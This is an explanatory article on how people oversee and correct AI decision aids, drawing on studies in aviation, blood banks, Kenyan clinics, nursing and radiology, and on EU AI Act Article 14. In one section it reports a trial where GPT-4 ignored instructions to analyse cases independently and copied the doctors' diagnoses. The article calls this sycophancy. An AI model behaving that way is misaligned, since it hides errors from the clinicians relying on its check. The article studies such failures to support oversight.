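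In five attempts at the hose task, the team ran 50 scripts, half of them without intervention. Eight failed, and the operator recovered from every failure. The team had built virtual arms that made the robot easier to position, and the operator used them for 99 per cent of arm commands. For the remaining 1 per cent, the operator moved individual joints, an older method the team had kept. Three of the five attempts would have failed if the team had removed this rarely used control to simplify the screen.

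Their team finished first of 26, with 52 of 60 possible points to the runner-up's 39. That is encouraging, but we can't tell how much of the lead came from coactive design, because the teams also differed in their software and operators, and no team entered the same robot program with and without the method.

### Fourteen heuristics

A designer without time for a full analysis might use a checklist. *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration* (Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo, 2025) lists 14 rules of thumb, grouped under five things a team has to do.

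| Function | What the design should do |
|---|---|
| Detecting events | Make signals easy to notice and tell apart; arrange data so that unusual events form a visible pattern |
| Making sense of them | Match the display to the complexity and uncertainty of the situation; show data alongside past values and expectations |
| Adapting | Interrupt and recommend no more forcefully than necessary; let people take full control; let them become more or less involved as needed |
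| Shifting perspective | Show the big picture and the details together; make it easy to move between views |
| Coordinating | Explain how the machine works in general; explain its current decision; show its mode and when that will change; make its behaviour predictable; reveal when it no longer fits the situation |

Some of these rules are more demanding than they look. An override button isn't enough to let people take full control, because the machine's output must also not sway their judgment too much. People can become more involved only if their workload leaves them time, so a company that adopts an aid to give each dispatcher twice as many flights may break this rule from the start.

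The last rule in the table addresses a problem that detectors of unfamiliar cases don't solve. Jalaeian and his co-authors assume that a machine can't reliably detect when it no longer fits the situation, so the display has to help a person notice. The display can show the machine's inputs and conclusions next to other information. If mud covers a self-driving car's camera, for example, the car may report an obstacle on a clear road. Someone who sees the camera image beside the car's obstacle map has a good chance of spotting the mistake, even if the car reports no fault.

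To develop the heuristics, the researchers reviewed 120 articles and condensed them into a set of requirements for machines. Eight practitioners used these requirements to evaluate five designs, and the researchers revised the requirements in response. Thirteen other practitioners then each evaluated two technologies, scoring every heuristic from 1 (clearly violated) to 5 (clearly applied) and explaining their scores. The researchers used their comments to revise the heuristics again.

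This process can show whether designers understand the rules and find them usable. It didn't measure whether operators perform better with designs that follow the rules, which the researchers say still needs to be evaluated. There is already some reason to doubt the rule on explaining current decisions. Jalaeian and his co-authors expect such explanations to help people avoid fixating on the machine's answer, but in the nursing experiment that Morey and Rayo ran with Woods, notes highlighting the relevant data made little difference when nurses also saw a prediction.

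### Could the theory turn out to be wrong?

The theory of joint cognitive systems is hard to test. When a person and a machine do badly together, its supporters can always blame the way the designers combined them.

*Understanding Cognitive Work* (Sanderson, 2017) describes how Woods and his colleagues address this problem. They treat each design as a hypothesis about how a tool will affect people's thinking, and put these ideas "into empirical jeopardy" by testing them with qualified people doing realistic work. In 1991, for instance, Kim Vicente tested a theory that operators handle unexpected faults better when a display shows how the parts of a process serve its purpose. He compared two displays for controlling the same heat process, only one of which followed the theory, so the results could count against it.

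That is a good answer for specific claims. If operators did no better with Vicente's display, designers would have a reason to doubt the principle behind it. But no experiment could refute the advice to treat people and machines as one unit, because it is a decision about what to study. Its supporters need to show that it is useful, ideally by having some teams design a system with the method and others without it, then comparing the results.

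### Is it worth the cost?

Coordination takes time. A dispatcher who handles 60 flights in a shift would need four hours to check the program's assumptions at four minutes per flight. Checking only the five flights near storms would take 20 minutes, but someone or something has to identify those five. Klein and his co-authors list limiting the time and effort spent on coordination as one of their ten challenges. They want machines to fit people's needs so that people don't have to do all the adapting.

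Making a machine easier to follow can also add to the operator's work. In *A framework for describing interaction*, Lundberg and Johansson (2020) describe an air traffic control tool that predicts conflicts between aircraft. It gives controllers another window to watch without removing anything from their screens, so they have to decide where to look when time is short. *The ironies of human factors* (2024) uses Bainbridge's word "irony" for a solution that enlarges the problem it was meant to solve, and considers whether research on cognitive systems has produced some of its own. One likely example is a display that is meant to help people supervise a machine but needs supervising itself.

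The analysis is slow. Sanderson describes researchers combining incident reports, interviews and recordings into a timeline, classifying what people did, and looking for patterns across many cases. She wrote in 2017 that they still lacked robust software for this.

Johnson and his co-authors reply that their method saved time. They had only nine months to prepare for the contest, and their table showed that the operator could easily recognise the hose, so they didn't write software to do it. The saving depends on an operator being available, which may be reasonable to expect for a disaster robot but not for a program that handles thousands of routine cases an hour.

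### More than one person and one machine

The rerouting table has two main parties, so there are two ways to assign one performer and one helper to each subtask. With four parties there are 12 ways, and with ten there are 90. Six subtasks with ten parties each give 540 arrangements to consider, before allowing for more than one helper.

*Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* criticises most models of people working with automation, including those meant for teams, for assuming one person and one machine. Emergencies such as wildfires involve many teams and machines, often in different places. Lundberg and Johansson similarly criticise older models for assuming a single automated system, when operators may face several that were added at different times and barely communicate with each other.

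Sanderson notes that a joint cognitive system can include several people and machines, along with the objects and rules they use. Designing for such a group is harder than defining it. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* draws on Edwin Hutchins's study of a US Navy ship, where ten people worked together to fix its position and none of them determined its course alone. It also cites research on aircraft carriers, whose crews shifted from a strict hierarchy to informal arrangements as conditions changed, without anyone planning the shift.

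Nobody could list every such arrangement in advance. The paper therefore suggests cognitive work analysis, which describes the limits on any arrangement, such as the number of ambulances in a region and the need to reach patients quickly. Within those limits, dispatchers, drivers and machines could divide the work differently as events unfold. The paper offers this hypothetical ambulance example as a starting point for discussion.

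Lundberg and Johansson developed a notation, somewhat like a musical score, that records when each person or machine can perceive something, decide and act. They used it to describe an episode in a control-tower simulator and a planned procedure for managing drones. A designer could use the notation to find points where the operator's last chance to act comes before the information arrives, a problem that a list of who does what would not show.

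## Which designs keep people able to correct the machine?

In critiquing, the person solves the problem and the computer checks the work for errors, whereas most decision aids answer first and leave a person to find the mistakes. A spelling checker is a critiquing system. It can flag a misspelt word in a contract without any knowledge of contract law, and if it misses one, the lawyer still has the contract she wrote herself.

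### Antibodies in a blood sample

The most direct comparison between critiquing and ordinary automation comes from blood banks. Before a transfusion, a medical technologist must identify certain antibodies in the patient's blood, because they could destroy red cells from the wrong donor. The technologist mixes the patient's plasma with several test cells, each carrying a known combination of antigens, the surface markers that antibodies attach to. If a cell with an antigen doesn't react, the technologist can usually rule out the matching antibody. But a weak antibody sometimes doesn't react, and following the rule then excludes an antibody the patient has.

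*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1996) describes a pilot study that tested two versions of a program with 32 certified technologists. One version completed parts of the analysis whenever the technologist asked. The other left the whole analysis to the technologist and commented on mistakes along the way. The first version led to 29 per cent more errors than the second.

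When an antibody is weak, every reaction in the sample may be faint. A program that applies the usual rule to such a sample can cross out the right antibody along with a dozen wrong ones and give the technologist a short, tidy list of the remaining candidates. A technologist who crosses out antibodies by hand has to look at each reaction, and may notice that they are all faint.

The team also compared technologists using the critic with a control group that had no decision support. In *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995), those who used the critic made significantly fewer misdiagnoses on four cases. The critic eliminated misdiagnoses in three of the cases, but some remained in the fourth. This is strong evidence that critiquing helps people, but weaker evidence about brittleness, because a single case with remaining errors can't establish how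 a critic performs where its own knowledge is poor.

### Why a critic may fail more gently

A critic is a program that reviews a person's solution, and it doesn't need to know how to solve the whole problem. *Critiquing systems for decision support* (Irandoust, 2006), a review for Canada's defence research agency, describes two kinds. An analytical critic checks the person's solution against a list of rules. One such program, JANUS, flagged bad arrangements of units in a kitchen plan, although it couldn't find every fault. A comparative critic works out its own solution and reports where the person's differs. This can confuse people when a problem has several good solutions, and it may push them towards the machine's.

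The difference matters outside the design envelope. In the earlier invented example of unfamiliar cases, operators were right 80 per cent of the time alone, but only 54 per cent of the time with an aid that was right 40 per cent of the time. Suppose the same machine works as a comparative critic. It objects whenever its own answer differs from the operator's, and operators switch to its answer 30 per cent of the time when it objects. If its errors are unrelated to theirs, they are right 68 per cent of the time.

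Now suppose an analytical critic's rules cover unfamiliar cases so badly that it catches no real errors and wrongly flags a tenth of the right answers. If operators again give way on 30 per cent of these flags, they lose 3 per cent of their right answers, and their accuracy falls to about 78 per cent, slightly lower than it would be without the critic.

This assumes that people still solve the problem as carefully as they would alone, and critiquing protects them only if they do. If they relied on the critic to catch their slips, and their own accuracy fell to 70 per cent, the final figure would be about 68 per cent, no better than with the comparative critic.

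Irandoust cites researchers who doubted that critiquing had much future in medical diagnosis, because the knowledge a critic would need is so hard to write down. With a language model, much of that knowledge doesn't have to be written down, because the model can process ordinary notes and already contains broad medical knowledge.

### A language model that checks the notes

Penda Health, a network of clinics around Nairobi, has used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a critic. Patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and an internship but not a full medical degree. As an officer fills in the patient's record, a program called AI Consult sends the notes to the model in the background. A green tick means the model found no problem. A yellow bell marks advice the officer may open or leave. The officer must read a red alert before continuing.

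Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without this critic. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 13 per cent fewer treatment errors and 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors among officers who had it, or roughly one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits. But the physicians judged care from the notes, and the critic also prompts officers to write fuller notes, so part of the gain may reflect better records rather than better care. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI.

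Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then ran a randomised trial in the same network, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They assigned 103 officers to work with or without the critic and enrolled 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the critic group and 2.0 per cent in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the critic, but the confidence interval ran from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

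The trial found no clear benefit to patients. Few treatments failed in either group, which left little room for improvement, and Agweyu and colleagues think a large effect is unlikely but a small one is possible. But the records improved again. Experts who reviewed 2,000 of them were more likely to rate the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate when the officer had the critic.

The critic was cheap. The model cost 4 cents per patient, and the median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

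### Late, wrong and ignored critiques

A correct critique may not change what the operator does. Agweyu and colleagues had a panel review 1,000 red alerts. The panel rated 918 of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed 195 of the alerts fully and 573 partly, and did not follow the other 232. Even if those 232 included all 82 alerts that the panel did not rate as safe and appropriate, officers did not follow at least 150 good ones. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases.

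Timing explains some of this. Penda's designers first considered running the check when the officer sent a patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. In testing, officers had often explained the next steps to the patient by then, and taking them back was awkward. The designers therefore moved the check to the moment the officer leaves a field in the record, such as the diagnosis. They also chose GPT-4o over slower reasoning models, because a better critique would be of little use if it arrived after the officer had decided.

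Too many alerts cause a different problem. Early versions raised red alerts over real gaps in the patient's history that no officer in a busy clinic would have time to fill. Officers might soon have stopped reading such alerts, so Penda made the threshold more lenient. In early versions, closing one red alert also triggered a new check of unfinished notes, which could produce another.

The green tick also carries a risk, because an officer could easily read it as approval when it means only that the model found nothing wrong. In the British mammogram experiment described earlier, readers missed more cancers when the AI failed to mark them. A critic that raises no alert outside its envelope could have the same effect, and reviewers can't detect this by checking red alerts, because the dangerous cases have no alert. Designers could show the tick only for problems the critic has proved able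 to check, and leave a blank elsewhere.

### Should the person answer first?

A simpler protection is to hide the machine's answer until the person has given their own. People who answer first have at least looked at the problem, and if the machine's answer differs, they have a reason to look again.

In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 70 American doctors diagnose written cases with a version of GPT-4, and varied when the doctors saw the model's opinion. One group saw it at the start. The other answered first, using reference works and search engines, and then received the model's opinion with a commentary on where it differed from theirs.

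Doctors who saw the model's opinion first averaged 85 per cent. Those who answered first averaged 75 per cent before seeing the model's opinion and 82 per cent afterwards. The difference between 85 and 82 per cent could be chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which would affect a patient most, doctors who saw the model's opinion first did significantly better, by about nine percentage points.

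This result is disappointing for answering first, but the trial wasn't a good test of its main purpose, which is to guard against bad advice. The model alone did about as well as either group of doctors, so doctors who leaned on it early were usually leaning on good advice, and the trial didn't deliberately include any bad advice. Even so, among the doctors who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases after they read the model's opinion, and rose in 52.

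In a 2022 experiment by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues, nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it.

Such scepticism can easily do more harm than good. For example, a design might make the operators who are right 80 per cent of the time on their own reject an extra tenth of the aid's advice, whether good or bad.

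| Per 1,000 cases | Aid right 95% of the time | Aid right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Extra right answers rejected | 95 | 40 |
| New errors from these | 19 | 8 |
| Extra wrong answers rejected | 5 | 60 |
| Errors corrected | 4 | 48 |
| Net result | 15 more errors | 40 fewer errors |

Rejecting more advice at random generally helps only when the person is more accurate than the aid. If 5 per cent of cases are of the unfamiliar kind in the right-hand column, the design adds about 12 errors per 1,000 cases overall. Operators need a better way to tell good advice from bad. Answering before they see the advice provides this only if they use their answer to examine any disagreement with the aid. In the Swedish eardrum study, all participants answered before they saw the AI's probabilities, but they still gave up more than half of their right answers when the advice was wrong.

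### When the machine copies the person

The doctors' trial also found a problem that older critiquing programs didn't have. Doctors in the group that answered first pasted their answers into the program along with the case. The designers had instructed the model to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it failed to do so.

Everett and colleagues checked a sample of 29 cases from each group. When the model was given the doctor's answers, its own list of possible diagnoses included all three of the doctor's in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent when it worked from the case alone. They connect this with sycophancy, language models' tendency to agree with their users, which training on human approval can encourage.

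A critic that drifts towards the doctor's opinion resembles the storm reviewer who works from the same forecast as the program. It will miss many of the doctor's errors, and its agreement will make the doctor more confident in them. The obvious fix is for the software to send the model the case without the doctor's answer, save the reply, and only then send the answer for comparison. Everett and colleagues didn't test this. It would require a second request to the model, which would cost a few cents at Penda's prices.

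Separation is harder for a critic like AI Consult because its only information about the patient is what the officer typed. It can flag a missing temperature, but it can't detect a rash the officer never wrote down.

### Prompts that force a check

Designers can also interrupt people before they accept an answer. Psychologists call these interruptions cognitive forcing functions, and medicine and aviation used them, in checklists for example, long before AI. In 2021 Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions with 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and some had to wait for it. People with these designs followed wrong suggestions less often than people who got a suggestion and an explanation without an interruption, but they gave the most effective designs the lowest ratings.

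Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of a biased AI, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking, presumably the people a forced check is meant for.

The wording of the prompt may matter more than the interruption. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, studied 214 people who used an AI for writing tasks, such as one based on a long set of product reviews. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some people had to answer questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a key step changed, and some about both, while others had no questions to answer.

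The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't make the work feel harder. Asking both sets of questions may not have helped, and may even have been harmful. In separate interviews with 12 people, users found the what-if questions more helpful, so a company that relied on its customers' preferences would probably choose the set that reduces overreliance less.

It makes sense to ask about assumptions, because systems outside their design envelope often fail through a false one. A dispatcher who had to name what the direct route depended on might well think of the storm forecast. But this is a guess, since planning a flight is very different from planning a summary. A badly planned summary also does less harm than a badly planned flight, and its reader has more time to spot the problem.

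Forced checks are practical only if they are rare. Half a minute on each of five plans a day adds up to only two and a half minutes, but requiring the same check on every permission request from an agent would bring back approval fatigue.

People also need an easy way to act on their doubts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI and were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Many programs let people accept an answer with one button but make them fill in a form to reject it. Making rejection as quick as acceptance takes little work and doesn't slow down anyone who agrees with the aid.

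### Showing the situation instead of the answer

An aid can describe the situation and leave the choice to the operator, or it can tell the operator what to do. In 2001 Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder compared the two in a simulator study of in-flight icing. Of the 27 pilots, nine flew without an aid, nine had a display that showed where ice was forming, and nine had one that told them how to respond. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and worst with the display that gave commands.

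A pilot who reads "ice on the tail" still has to work out what to do, and can compare the message with how the aircraft feels, whereas a pilot given a command can act without that reasoning. However, describing the situation is slower, and a wrong description still misleads the pilot.

Another approach is to show how likely the machine is to be right. John McGuirl and Sarter gave 30 pilots a similar icing aid in 2006. Half knew only its overall reliability, while the others saw a confidence estimate that changed from moment to moment. Pilots with the changing display stalled less often and were more likely to reverse a decision that wasn't working.

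A display of changing confidence is therefore one of the few with good results when the advice is wrong. It depends on the confidence falling when the aid is wrong, which the experimenters could arrange in a simulator. A real model may be most confident about something it has never seen, as in the example of the airplane and the cat-and-dog classifier. So a confidence display is worth having for ambiguous cases, but operators shouldn't count on it for new ones. A forecast's age, or a sensor reading that disagrees with the others, is often a more dependable warning because it doesn't come from the model.

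### Do explanations help?

The evidence that explanations help people correct the machine is poor, although many people expect them to. In an experiment summarised in *From model failure to system harm*, 457 clinicians made diagnoses with an AI that was sometimes systematically biased. The biased advice reduced their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and pictures marking what the AI had based its answer on did not significantly reduce that loss. The notes in the nursing experiment also helped little once nurses had a prediction.

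An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing. *AI Consilium* (2026), which reviews trials of language models in medicine, mentions a study in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained substantial errors.

Explanations help when they make the answer quick to check. *AI Watchdog* cites five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Anyone can follow a line drawn through a maze and see whether it crosses a wall, but checking a paragraph on why a patient probably has pneumonia means making the diagnosis again. In the Avianca case, fluent summaries of court decisions did not help the lawyer check whether the decisions were real, while a link to each decision in an official database would have exposed the invented ones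 in seconds.

*Criticality* (Srinivasan, Palani and Chang, 2026) describes a tool that lists the assumptions behind a language model's reasoning, finds evidence for each claim, and labels that evidence as supporting, neutral or contradictory. Thirteen people used both the tool and ChatGPT 5 Pro, and they gave better reasons for their decisions with the tool. The study's summary doesn't report whether they also accepted fewer errors. The labels also come from a model, so a user who trusts a label without opening the source is still relying on output they haven't checked.

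### Giving the task back for a while

None of these displays helps an operator who has stopped paying attention. One remedy is to return the task to the operator at intervals. Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy tried this in 1996. They used three half-hour sessions of the kind of simulated flight used in the 1993 complacency experiment, with an automated routine monitoring the gauges.

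For the first 40 minutes, everyone was bad at noticing when the automation failed. One group then had to watch the gauges without it for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been missing too many failures got the task back. When the automation resumed, both groups caught significantly more of its failures than before. A control group that kept the automation throughout didn't improve.

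People caught more failures after the automation came back, which is the outcome that matters and a good result for ten minutes of manual work in an hour and a half. But the study measured this benefit only over the remaining 40 minutes, and failures were far more frequent than in a real cockpit. Each switch to manual control is also a handover, which carries its own risks. A control room should schedule it for a quiet period and tell the operator in advance, which is easier at a power plant than in a car.

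### Training on the aid's mistakes

Dratsch's mammogram study began with correct suggestions to build trust. Training can instead let people catch the aid's errors before they depend on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that early experience with a system strongly affects how people use it later.

In 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues tested whether people check an automated aid more carefully if they have seen it make mistakes during training. Twenty-four engineering students ran a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults, and only some of them saw wrong diagnoses in training. Those students later checked more of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, but the training did not reliably stop them from following a wrong one.

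Such training has an advantage over general warnings because it can show how the aid goes wrong. A nurse who has seen a risk score stay low for a patient with a normal temperature and a racing heart knows what to look for. However, instructors can only demonstrate failures they know about. They also need to show enough correct advice from the aid, or people may learn to reject all of it.

### Practice without the aid

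There is little good evidence that practice keeps operators' skills from fading, though it is the obvious remedy. A 2010 study by Matthew Ebbatson and colleagues found that the hand-flying performance of 66 professional pilots was related to their recent flying experience. This doesn't prove that practice made the difference, since keen and skilful pilots may choose to fly by hand more often.

In the colonoscopy studies, unaided detection fell at the Polish centres but not at the Japanese one, although all of them kept doing some examinations without the software. If the Polish doctors lost attention rather than skill, more unaided days might not have helped. They may have needed a reason to concentrate, such as a report of their own detection rate on those days.

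Practice should also concentrate on the skills people lose. The airline pilots in Casner's study lost mental skills such as navigating without a map display. Hand-flying with every screen working would not exercise those skills, so an hour in a simulator with the map switched off would be more useful.

Critiquing gives people practice during normal work, because they do the whole task every time. At Penda, the share of visits that initially set off a red alert fell from 45 to 35 per cent among officers with the critic. Korom and colleagues interpret this as officers learning to avoid the mistakes, but the officers may partly have learned what to type to satisfy the program. Removing the critic for a month and having physicians judge the care directly would show which it was.

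### Comparing the designs

Returning the task to operators revives their attention, and a display of the situation gives them information, so they may need both. Adding more remedies isn't always better, though, as the combined prompts in Ghosh's experiment suggest. The table lists the main evidence for each remedy.

| Design | Main evidence | When the machine is wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiquing | Blood-bank pilot (32 technologists); Kenyan trial (103 officers) | Fewer errors than with partial automation in the pilot; little direct evidence on wrong critiques | About 4 cents per patient in Kenya; people ignore many good alerts |
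| Person answers first | Diagnosis trial (70 doctors); X-ray study (19 radiologists) | Less agreement with wrong advice, but also with right advice | About a minute per case; the model may copy the person |
| Forced checks | Experiments with 199, 373 and 214 people | Less overreliance in two, no effect in one | Extra time; users dislike the designs that work |
| Describing the situation | Icing simulator (27 pilots) | Less harm than from commands, but worse than no aid | The operator has to work out what to do |
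| Changing confidence display | Icing simulator (30 pilots) | Fewer stalls and more reversed decisions | Fails if the model is confidently wrong |
| Explanations | Experiments with 457 clinicians and 731 other people | No significant protection, unless the answer is quick to check | Reading time; may make errors more convincing |
| Returning the task | Flight simulation (three half-hour sessions) | More failures caught for at least 40 minutes | Ten minutes of manual work; extra handovers |
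| Training on failures | Process-control simulation (24 students) | More checking, but some people still followed wrong advice | Training time; covers known failures only |
| Practice without the aid | Observational studies of pilots and doctors | No direct test; unaided skill fell at the Polish centres but not at the Japanese one | Loses the aid's benefit during practice |

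## How can people and machine be tested together, and what do the rules require?

A hospital that adopts one of these designs still has to find out whether its nurses can catch the alarm's mistakes, and asking them is unreliable. The nursing researchers point out in AI Frontiers that in 2025 the nonprofit METR found that software developers took 19 per cent longer with the AI tools of the time but believed they had finished 20 per cent faster.

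Joint activity testing measures people and machine together on cases where the machine does well, moderately and badly. Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, describe using it in healthcare and intelligence analysis. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose cases that range from easy to very hard.
2. Run the machine on them, and make sure that its performance varies widely.
3. Have people work through the cases, sometimes with the machine and sometimes without it.
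4. Report the results separately for each level of machine performance, not as one average.

### A plan for a hospital alarm

Suppose a hospital is considering a tool that warns nurses when a patient may soon deteriorate. The test team uses old records, so it knows what happened to each patient. Experienced nurses rate the cases as easy, medium or hard without seeing the tool's output. The team then runs the tool and sorts its predictions into good, middling and misleading. Combining the two ratings gives nine kinds of case. The test needs 36 cases if it includes two patients who deteriorated and two who didn't for each kind.

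The misleading predictions will take longest to find. If the tool badly misjudges 2 per cent of patients, the team will have to search about 600 records to find 12 such patients, and more if few of the misjudged patients are easy cases.

The number of nurses needed depends on how small an effect the hospital wants to detect. Suppose nurses alone make the right decision for 75 per cent of patients, and the hospital wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 60 per cent when the tool is misleading. By the standard formula, it needs about 150 decisions with the tool and 150 without. A nurse could judge 12 different patients in an hour, four at each level of machine performance, using the tool for two of each four. Seventy-five nurses would provide enough decisions, but decisions by the same nurse or about the same patient tend to be alike, so a cautious team might recruit 100. Detecting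 a fall from 75 to 70 per cent would require about 1,250 decisions in each condition.

These are invented results for the 100 nurses, as percentages of correct decisions. For simplicity, nurses without the tool do equally well on the cases it judges well and the cases it judges badly.

| Patients | Without the tool | Good prediction | Middling prediction | Misleading prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
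| Easy | 95% | 98% | 94% | 65% |
| Medium | 75% | 90% | 78% | 55% |
| Hard | 55% | 82% | 62% | 45% |
| All | 75% | 90% | 78% | 55% |

The tool worsens nurses' judgments most on easy patients, whom they almost always judged correctly without it. The hospital might therefore try showing the vital signs before the prediction, then repeat the test. It should give less weight to the ten-point loss on hard patients, because each figure for the tool in the first three rows comes from about 67 decisions, and a difference that small could be chance.

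Another hospital, even one with unusual patients, can also work out its own average from the table, assuming that its nurses respond in the same way. It couldn't do that from the first hospital's average alone. If the tool's predictions were all either good or misleading, nurses would do worse overall with the tool than without it once more than 43 per cent were misleading.

Ohio State University's page *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes graphs that plot the joint performance of people and machine against difficulty. A sudden drop in the curve suggests brittleness. Morey and Rayo hope that such results will help people anticipate untested scenarios. That seems reasonable when the scenario is a more severe version of a tested problem, such as a faster heart rate. But such a curve wouldn't show what nurses would do if the tool displayed another patient's readings.

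### Why not just fix the errors?

Morey, Rayo and Woods propose three rules for testing AI before its use in safety-critical work. Developers should test the AI with people, because neither experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes. They should include cases where the AI excels, struggles and fails, and consider each group of cases separately. They should not rely on patching the failures they find.

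The third rule is the least obvious. Suppose the test shows that the alarm misses patients with a normal temperature and a racing heart. The developer retrains it on such patients, and it passes the repeated test. But the test found that fault only because someone had included such patients, and retraining may have introduced new faults elsewhere. The researchers would rather put the effort into helping nurses recognise and recover from failures of any kind. Fixing a known fault is still worthwhile, as long as nobody then treats the tool as safe.

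According to the three researchers, every tool they tested looked impressive by itself, which put organizations under pressure to adopt it. They say every joint test then exposed significant weaknesses, and some organizations used the results to reject a tool or invest more in it. The researchers developed the testing method themselves, and they don't report whether the organizations that used it had fewer accidents afterwards.

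### What a joint test can miss

Most hospitals can afford a hundred hours of nurses' time, but preparing the cases and analysing the results also takes expertise. Morey and his co-authors acknowledge that their method is slower and more expensive than automated tests of the AI alone, and they are developing software to make it quicker. The test also has to be repeated, and paid for again, whenever an update changes the tool's predictions.

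A simulated case also leaves out much of the job. The nurse in the test has no other patients and can't walk over to the bed, so the results could be better or worse than on a ward.

Participants may also come to expect failures. In the plan above, a third of the predictions are misleading, and a nurse who notices two of them may begin to double-check the rest. In the 1993 monitoring experiment, people were much better at catching failures when the automation's reliability kept changing. The test could therefore underestimate the harm from misleading predictions on a ward, where failures are rare. If only one prediction in 20 were misleading, the team would need 4,000 decisions with the tool, instead of 600, to see 200 responses to misleading predictions. A check that needs fewer decisions is to analyse each nurse's response to their first misleading prediction separately.

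Tests cannot include cases nobody has foreseen. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) reviewed ways to evaluate human-AI teams at or beyond the limits of the AI system's competence and judged them promising but in need of more research.

Tests can omit even a foreseeable failure. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software called MCAS could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the unwanted nose-down movement in a simulator. But Boeing had not simulated the sensor fault itself, which also set off several other cockpit warnings, so the test pilots faced an easier problem than the crews on the two flights.

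Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, call these crashes typical, if egregious. In their account, modern aircraft accidents happen because the software's safety requirements were wrong, often after engineers overlooked or misjudged a hazard, and not because the software failed to meet them.

### Learning from failures in use

Use on the ward can reveal some problems that testing missed. *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework*, a review of AI in nursing, reports that commercial models for predicting sepsis, a dangerous response to infection, performed substantially worse in real hospitals than during development. *NAIL-G*, another nursing framework, suggests that hospitals could track measures such as the number of AI incidents and near misses reported each quarter, the time taken to deal with them, and the share of recommendations that staff check independently.

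Incident reports capture only the failures that someone notices. Suppose the alarm misjudges 200 patients in a year, and nurses make the right decision for 110 of them. If the nurses report one in ten of those 110 cases, the hospital receives 11 reports. The hospital may never connect the other 90 patients with the tool. If the number of reports doubles the next year, the tool may have become worse, or a new manager may have encouraged reporting.

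The hospital can find more of the hidden failures by comparing predictions with what later happened to patients. But a patient who recovers after a correct warning and prompt treatment looks like a false alarm in the records, so someone has to read a sample of the cases.

Another option is to plant cases with known answers in ordinary work. Some airport scanners add fake images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags to see whether the screeners notice. A radiology department could mix in old scans, but a fake emergency on a ward would take nurses away from real patients.

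Monitoring also needs someone with the power to act on the results. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish real-time oversight, such as a radiologist correcting one report, from systemic oversight, in which someone follows results over weeks and can have the system retrained or the work reorganized. Someone who reviews a month of predictions might notice that an alarm has been getting worse since a change of equipment, which a nurse can't tell from one odd prediction.

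Evidence on AI agents in real use is still scarce. In *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) found 28 relevant reports, 13 of which clearly described an agent by their definition. Only two of those 13 evaluated nurses working with the system in live care, and none of the 28 evaluated what happened to accountability after an AI error.

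### What Article 14 requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act has the most explicit rule on human oversight. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop high-risk AI systems, to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires deployers, the organizations that use these systems, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

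Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They worry that providers will treat it as a duty to print a warning. A warning wouldn't reduce overseers' workload, which is one of many causes of the bias that the deployer controls. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, the measures have to work.

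*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by comparing Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. Article 22 concerns whether a person took part in the decision, while Article 14 also requires that the person be able to monitor the system and intervene.

Proving a violation would be difficult. One wrong decision is rarely enough to show that automation bias caused it, and some decisions, such as court judgments, have no independent right answer to check them against. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who might examine the instructions and the time stamps. Time stamps could show that an official approved 100 recommendations in five minutes and so clearly didn't review them, but an official who considers each recommendation carefully can still be wrong.

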